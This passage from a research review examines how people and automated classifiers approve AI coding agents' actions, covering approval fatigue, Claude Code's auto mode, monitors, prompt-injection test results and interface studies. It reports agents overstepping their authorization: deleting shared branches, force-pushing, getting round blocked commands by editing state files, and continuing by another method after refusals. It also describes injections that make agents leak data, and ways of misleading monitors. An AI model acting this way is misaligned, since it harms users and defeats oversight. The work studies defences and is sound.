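Althoubi replies that fixed checks handle mechanical work, such as finding misspelled options or counting the hours since a booking, so that slower and more expensive forms of review can focus on whether an action is the right one. This is plausible, but the experiments used simulated customers and no human reviewers, so they did not test whether people judge intentions better when software handles the rest. The benefit also depends on who receives the alarms, because a check that sends a person 686 false alarms takes up the attention that an exact check would save by blocking actions without asking anyone.

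Fixed rules can also block a change until the customer confirms it, even though the rules themselves can't determine whether the customer wants it. In the NOMOS tests, missing customer confirmation caused 61% of the blocks on airline tasks and 84% on retail tasks.

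## Permission prompts and the automated reviewer in Claude Code

When a fixed rule cannot determine whether the user wants an action, the system can ask the user. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The prompt shows the raw command. Wang and colleagues consider this enough for technical users to judge the action, but usually not enough for others.

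A permission prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it. Anthropic concluded that many users had stopped reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 it described auto mode, in which a second language model makes most of the approval decisions. By late November, auto mode was the default for new terminal sessions on every plan.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August. Users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of plans, and Anthropic infers that many people approve commands by reflex.

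The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. If 1% of proposed commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received. The comparison with plans is also imperfect. A user who rejects a plan in Claude Code can stay in planning and tell the agent what to change, so some rejections are a normal part of drafting.

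Users' settings are better evidence because they show how far people go to avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's February data that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in a larger share.

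*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

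Reviewers of agents' finished code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same repositories over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The reviewers may have learned which changes they could trust, so they did not necessarily miss more errors.

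### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them, and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

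How closely users examine a permission request depends on what it is for. Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely when an agent requests permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, while 56.1% would never grant administrator access. Many also consider whether the action fits the task and whether they could undo it. One interviewee asks the agent for the reason behind a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion by hand. Time pressure can override this caution. Another interviewee, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

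One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method was consistent with the earlier refusals. Someone who refuses access to a password file may object to that file alone or to any method that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should let users specify which they mean.

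People who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavier use of agents might explain both their knowledge of incidents and their approvals, but the result gives little support to the idea that awareness of the risks is enough to make developers review actions closely.

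These are self-reports, and people may overestimate how careful they are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recorded decisions directly. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each action came with a plain-language description. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

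For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of the seven, so this approach protected them no better than asking about everything. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

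Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not include a call, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Because users can welcome an action that goes beyond their request, it is difficult for any reviewer, human or automated, to judge an action from the request alone.

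### How auto mode decides

Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly to handle agents that misunderstand the situation or take too much initiative. In one case from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

Most actions never reach the classifier, the model that decides in the user's place. Actions that only read or search files usually run immediately. So do most edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. The user's own rules also apply before the classifier, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as "allow any Python command". The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

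The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip this slower reasoning.

In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages because an agent might argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved it. The simulated approvers of Kodathala and colleagues were vulnerable to this kind of influence when they accepted the agent's description of an action.

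The classifier also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, because web pages and files can contain prompt injections, which are planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation". The classifier doesn't see the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an injection.

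Without the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. But Anthropic found that adding the messages and results made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

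Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including the project's standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. If another program changes a command after the review, Claude Code can refuse to run it. In a feature called Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's program once before it runs but still does not review the tool calls inside it.

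When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how often an agent can reword a blocked action and try again, but it leaves the final decision to the user, whom auto mode was meant to interrupt less.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

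| | False alarms on real calls | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through some harmful actions that the first stage would stop. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of them harmful, the first stage alone would stop about 93 harmful actions and 842 acceptable ones. Both stages together would stop about 83 harmful actions and 40 acceptable ones. About two thirds of the stops would then be correct, compared with one in ten for the first stage alone.

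False alarms can still add up over a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 acceptable actions has a 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁶) of at least one false alarm. Anthropic cites one customer, the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode was doing useful work. False alarms alone could produce a similar figure, so we can't tell whether it reflects useful work without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

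The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval for actions of this kind is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also consists only of actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss more often.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. Anthropic's current documentation is stricter and requires the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such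 as the branch, to lift such a block. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough.

The classifier did much worse on tasks chosen for their ambiguity. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 infrastructure tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. Claude Code's permission system let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which bypass the classifier. For instance, when the usual command was unavailable, agents sometimes got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state.

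Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think these results contradict Anthropic's figures, because they designed the tasks to be difficult and real requests are often clearer. Their April test also predates several changes to auto mode.

OpenAI's automated reviewer makes a similar tradeoff. In a typical set of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of those, so only three interrupted the user. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it and don't expect such a system to provide deterministic guarantees.

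### One dangerous command in a coding session

Planting a harmful command tests whether people would catch it, which approval rates don't measure. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were in a study but not that it concerned their approvals.

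People refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The remaining harm, h(1 − c), would therefore be 0.86h with people reviewing the commands and 0.11h with auto mode, about an eighth as much.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster. Fatigue within the session also explains only part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or seen little reason for care because nothing of their own was at risk.

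Yan's participants blocked overreach far more often than those in the coding study, but they saw only 18 actions, each described in plain language, and more than a third were overreaching. Participants in the coding study saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The two results don't show which of these differences matters most, but they do show that the human catch rate varies between settings.

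### Whether people catch what the classifier misses

Manual review would still be valuable as a second gate if people noticed the commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused six that the classifier allowed. These figures are enough to reconstruct the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
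|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the automated reviewer or the person could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053. Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and requires a prompt for every command.

Human review added little to the classifier's catch rate, mainly because people refused so few commands of any kind, but also because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16, but they refused only six. Even with independent errors, the gain would have been small, bringing the combined catch rate to 90.5%. A more attentive reviewer who independently refused 60% of the commands would raise the combined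 rate to about 96%.

A difference of ten commands would be unlikely to arise by chance if the trials were independent, but Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, one that looked harmless to both people and the classifier could account for much of the overlap.

### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic developed auto mode, commissioned the study and has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

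The study's design may also have favoured the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. The planted command was clearly dangerous and unrelated to the work in progress, whereas a real overreaching action often looks like a reasonable next step. The classifier compares each action with the user's request, which should make an unrelated command easier to detect. Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study.

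Data from real use point in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

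The classifier is a language model, so its verdicts can vary and its errors can change with each update. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5, now the default model for auto mode's classifier, label what various software tools could do. Yan's labelling system differed from the classifier's, but the test shows how such a model behaves on close cases. Over ten repetitions, the model changed its label for the type of action on five of ten difficult tools, but gave ten clear tools the same labels every time.

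Improving a model can also introduce new misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Adding an entry to a deny list doesn't remove the existing entries.

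### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios containing text planted to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or steal login details, and ran each scenario ten times per model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance is

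p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 720, this gives an upper limit of about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same planted text and task, and differ mainly because the model's output varies. If each scenario either always works or never works, nine of its ten runs add no information, so the test effectively has 72 observations and the upper limit is about 4%.

The truth probably lies somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario and m is the number of runs per scenario, the effective number of attempts is

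n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts provide about as much information as 131 independent ones, and the limit is about 2.3%. More runs of the same scenarios would help find attacks that work only occasionally, but a tighter limit on the risk from unfamiliar attacks requires more scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* describes browser tests of Opus 5 with auto mode in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts once, the limit for those tests is also about 2.3%.

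The zero is also stronger evidence about the agents than about auto mode, because there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Without it, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09% of attempts on average, which would be about two successes in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. OpenAI's automated reviewer had more to prevent. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer.

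All these limits hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, but it had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who targets auto mode directly can keep trying until something works. According to Willison, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that he said worked 80% of the time.

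### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. This advice does not necessarily conflict with the human catch rate of 13.6%, which describes people handling a stream of mostly routine prompts. Someone who expects a dangerous change and reviews only a few commands may do better. Most of the practitioners say they pay more attention to important or risky work, which makes this plausible, but Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

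Claude Code users can combine the two forms of review by requiring a prompt for particular commands, such as every `git push`, and leaving the rest to auto mode. They can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which the classifier treats as a reason to block. That limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule where the limit must hold. A deny rule matches the command as written and has the same weaknesses as any list of commands. For the few actions that do reach a person, an approval screen that shows more than a single line of raw command may make it easier to decide carefully.

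## What the approver is shown

People may approve a harmful action because they don't look at the request, or because the request leaves out what they need to judge it. These problems need different remedies, since adding the missing information doesn't help someone who has stopped reading. Both problems appear in research on security warnings. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), earlier studies attribute dismissed warnings either to habituation, in which people respond less to a notice they have seen many times, or to misunderstanding the warning.

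### Warnings that people stop reading

Habituation starts quickly. In brain scans reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people also act less carefully. Every weekday for three weeks, students downloaded, tried and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store built for the study. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Students had to avoid apps that requested any of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos. They passed a quiz on these four before starting, and the instructions warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many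 dangerous apps.

The 102 students in the analysis knew what to look for, the screen showed it, and they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Even so, when the warning always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. In another group, whose warning looked different each time, the share fell only to 76%. The changing warnings contained no extra information, so the difference suggests that attention was the main limit. Students also rejected risky apps more often after a day or more without warnings.

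*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cautions that people who learn to ignore warnings in one setting may do the same in a similar one. People seem to ignore agents' permission prompts too. Of 16 participants in a study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

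Habituation is harder to identify when the quality of the requests may have changed too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the code reviewers whose approval rates rose most wrote about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those with stable approval rates did not comment less. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the first group were inspecting less. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on, so better code could produce the same pattern.

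### A harmless request that completes a forbidden workflow

An approver who reads carefully can still miss a problem if the screen leaves out the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and report the results to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

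The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so a careful approver would have no reason to refuse. A screen drawn from the actual call would show the tool, the recipient and the file name, but not that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because recognising it requires relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Cumulative violations don't require an attacker, since an agent that misunderstood "summary totals only" could build the same file. Huang (2026) makes the general point in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users express a goal but permissions apply to single operations, and the harm comes from what the operations do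 together. A log could contain 47 approvals without showing the combined result.

### Tracking where a file's contents came from

Hossain and colleagues' remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which combines an approval screen with a program called the monitor. A recorder that the agent cannot modify logs every tool call with its actual arguments and effects. The monitor uses this log, and never the agent's own account, to build a graph of which files came from which sources and who has access to them. If the agent writes a file z after reading the inputs z_1 to z_k, the new file inherits the ancestry L of every input:

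L(z) ⊇ L(z_1) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

This rule is cautious. It may count inputs that contributed nothing to the file, so that a sensitive source doesn't drop out of the record. In the invoice example, the log shows that the agent selected raw rows before it built report.csv, so the file's ancestry includes those rows.

The monitor can't tell from a file's sources alone whether the agent may send it, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. It therefore has to check both the sources and how the agent derived the file against the user's restriction. It works out the combined effect of the pending action and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence is not treated as a sign of safety.

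The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the file's history next to the exact transfer the agent has requested. A statement of the combined effect appears directly above the buttons. In the example, it begins with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then states that the auditor would receive that file. The transfer is not labeled a violation, so the approver must compare the effect with the restriction. The approver can also open the recorded events that support the statement.

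### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four screens but don't say whether the assignment was random. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 requests, six harmless and six unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. A session took about 20 minutes.

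The simplest screen showed a short description of the action, like a conventional prompt. Another added the exact arguments of the call. A third also included the user's restriction and a complete chronological log. A fourth, the ledger screen, contained the same facts as the log screen but organised them around the combined effect.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
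|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

From the simplest screen to the ledger, the catch rate rises from 45.0% to 75.8%, and the false alarm rate rises from 8.3% to 14.2%. People might catch more unsafe requests just by refusing more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates this tendency from the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. It measures that ability as

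d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where c and f are again the catch and false alarm rates, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A value of 0 means guessing. The pooled results give a d′ of about 1.26 for the short description, 1.45 for the exact arguments, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the ledger. The volunteers thus became more willing to refuse, but they also became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

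### More information or better organisation

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the short description, which was the simplest screen, and the ledger. Most of the drop, 22.5 points, came from the information added in the log. The ledger organised the same facts better, which accounts for the other 8.3 points, or ten decisions out of 120.

The gain from organisation could be due to chance. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They give no interval for the gain from information. If its margin of error is also about 12 points either way, the 22.5-point gain is clearly above zero.

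The other differences between the ledger and the log are also modest. Volunteers answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger and 76.7% with the log, but the interval for this difference also includes zero. They decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, and the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Both screens took much more effort than the short description, scoring 43.0 and 44.3 on a standard workload scale, compared with 27.3.

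The results don't clearly show that the ledger helps most with cumulative violations, as it should if it works by connecting separate steps. With the ledger instead of the log, approvals of cumulative violations fell from 29 to 22 out of 80 (8.8 percentage points), and approvals of local ones fell from 10 to 7 out of 40 (7.5 percentage points). For violations that hinged on a dependency across several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress too much when data has passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. These groups are too small to confirm any difference between types of violation.

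### The monitor without a reviewer

In the user study, the statements about combined effects were correct. In practice, the monitor has to work out these effects itself, and any violation it misses does not appear in the statement. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately on 120 scripted unsafe actions and 120 harmless ones. It detected 107 of the unsafe actions (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two.

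The monitor detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. When the researchers removed the links between files, its detection of cumulative violations fell to 60.0%. Without the user's restriction, it fell to 37.5%, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general alarm about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for a monitor that is given the user's own restrictions.

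The monitor can also act as a gate that blocks violations and unknowns. In 120 runs with attacks, the gate cut the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for one running Qwen3-8B. With the gate, the first agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104, and the second completed 106 instead of 110. Both models are small by current standards. The results also depend on a complete log: when part of it was missing, the monitor detected only 63.8% of cumulative violations, and the gate let agents finish only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Attacks adapted to the monitor lowered detection to 75.0%.

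The monitor alone detected a larger share of violations than people did with the ledger screen, although the tests were different. If software can recognise a violation, sending the case to a person risks a mistaken approval. Hossain and colleagues propose that the gate decide the clear cases and people handle the unknowns. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of them harmful, a monitor that performed as in the scripted test would block 89 harmful actions and about 413 harmless ones, and let six harmful ones through. A person would review about 170 unknowns, of which five would be harmful. Harmful requests would probably still be rare, at about 3% of what the person sees, but these figures are rough because they rest on only eight unknowns.

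### Why people caught more than they do in routine use

Volunteers in the ledger study refused 45% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, while people in Anthropic's coding study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. That gap is about as large as the improvement from the simplest screen to the ledger. Anthropic's planted command was plainly visible in the prompt, whereas two thirds of the violations in the ledger study depended on earlier steps. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain the lower refusal rate in the coding study.

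One likely reason is that half the requests in the ledger study were unsafe, whereas Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in each session. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people tend to miss things that seldom occur, in an experiment modelled on tasks such as baggage screening. People missed 30% of targets when they appeared in 1% of trials, compared with 7% when they appeared in 50%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when reading them in a set with many more positive cases.

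Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people require before they report a target. It has little effect on how well they can tell targets from other items, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain. The ledger results can illustrate what such a shift would do. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If reviewers refused 3% of harmless requests and kept the same d′, the catch rate would be

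c = Φ(d′ + z(0.03))

where Φ converts a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. This gives 46% for the ledger and 27% for the short description, compared with 76% and 45% in the study. The better screen would still help, but it would let through more than half of the unsafe requests.

People may also stop paying attention when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If attention drifts, d′ would also fall, and the estimates of 46% and 27% would be too high.

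It is less certain that the effect carries over to approvals. In some studies that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on road hazards, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told whether their answers were right. Approvers seldom get explicit feedback. However, a long run of approvals without visible harm may have a similar effect, because approvers also learn from it that harmful requests are rare.

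The volunteers in the ledger study also knew that their job was to judge requests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people other work, such as choosing the best job candidate with an agent's help. The agent had been compromised, for example by a hidden note in a résumé that changed how the agent ranked it. Only 8.6% of those who saw a general disclaimer at the start later reported anything unusual or were unsure, compared with 25.0% of those who saw an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output. One participant explained, "I was more focused on solving problems."

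These percentages measure how many people noticed something odd, not how many refused the request. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the groups that saw each warning, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable. Even so, most people missed the deception when they were focused on another task, as people usually are when an agent interrupts their work.

Short sessions probably helped as well. The ledger volunteers made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, which left little time for habituation. The students in Vance and colleagues' study rejected 87% of risky apps at the start, and that rate took weeks to decline.

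### What a field test would need

A field test would have to follow people through their own work for several weeks, with harmful requests as rare as they are in practice. The app store experiment is a useful model because the students used their own phones and believed the study was about how people rank apps. But about a third of the warnings they saw were risky, far more than an agent's user would normally see.

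Real harmful requests may be too rare to measure how often approvers catch them, so researchers would have to plant some, as Anthropic did. They would have to do so sparingly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how people miss fewer rare targets when known targets are inserted and feedback is given. An employer might welcome that effect, but in a field test it would inflate the catch rate the researchers wanted to measure.

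The test would also need many more people than the 20 per screen in the ledger study. It would take about 455 independent unsafe requests per screen to detect a difference as large as the one between the log (32.5%) and the ledger (24.2%) with 80% power at the 5% significance level. If each person saw only one request, each screen would need as many people as requests.

Decision times matter more when requests are frequent. At the speeds in the ledger study, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 with the short description. Busy reviewers might start skimming the longer screen, so a field test should track reading times and refusals of harmless requests from week to week. The test should also include some wrong or incomplete statements, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, to check whether reviewers examine the evidence or trust the summary.

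Researchers would also have to define an unsafe request. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.52. The ledger study avoided this difficulty by giving every task an explicit restriction. Many real requests have none, so the monitor has nothing to compare the combined effect against. A field test could use only tasks where users have written down what must not happen, or ask users afterwards which approved actions they would have refused had they known the full effect.

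## How often to ask for confirmation

A more informative approval screen takes longer to read, so how often an agent asks matters more. Confirming every step lets a person stop an error before it spreads, but supervising may take as long as doing the work by hand. If the person confirms only at the end, the agent can work without interruption, but one early mistake can spoil everything built on it. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 30.8% review an agent's changes step by step.

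Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, look for points between these extremes that minimise the total time a task takes. Their agent carries out some steps, then pauses and asks the person to confirm whether the result so far is right.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step in the first task and only the final result in the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

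Most participants handled errors in the same sequence. To confirm the result, they compared the final screen with what they wanted. If it looked wrong, they went through the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. For example, one agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. Participants then told the agent what to change, and it redid the work from that step onwards.

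All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 reached correction. In five trials, the participant missed an existing error. In two others, participants found it easier to repair the file themselves.

### The expected-time model

The model divides a task into N steps. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

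T[i, j] = t_confirm(j) + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ_{m=i+1}^{j} F(i, m) · [ Σ_{k=i+1}^{m} t_diagnose(k) + t_correct(m) + Σ_{k=m}^{j} t_redo(k) + V(m − 1) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_k | The chance that the agent gets step k right if all earlier steps are right |
| P(i, j) | The chance that steps i + 1 to j are all right, p_{i+1} × … × p_j |
| F(i, m) | The chance that step m is the first wrong one, p_{i+1} × … × p_{m−1} × (1 − p_m) |
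| t_confirm(j) | The time the person needs to judge the result after step j |
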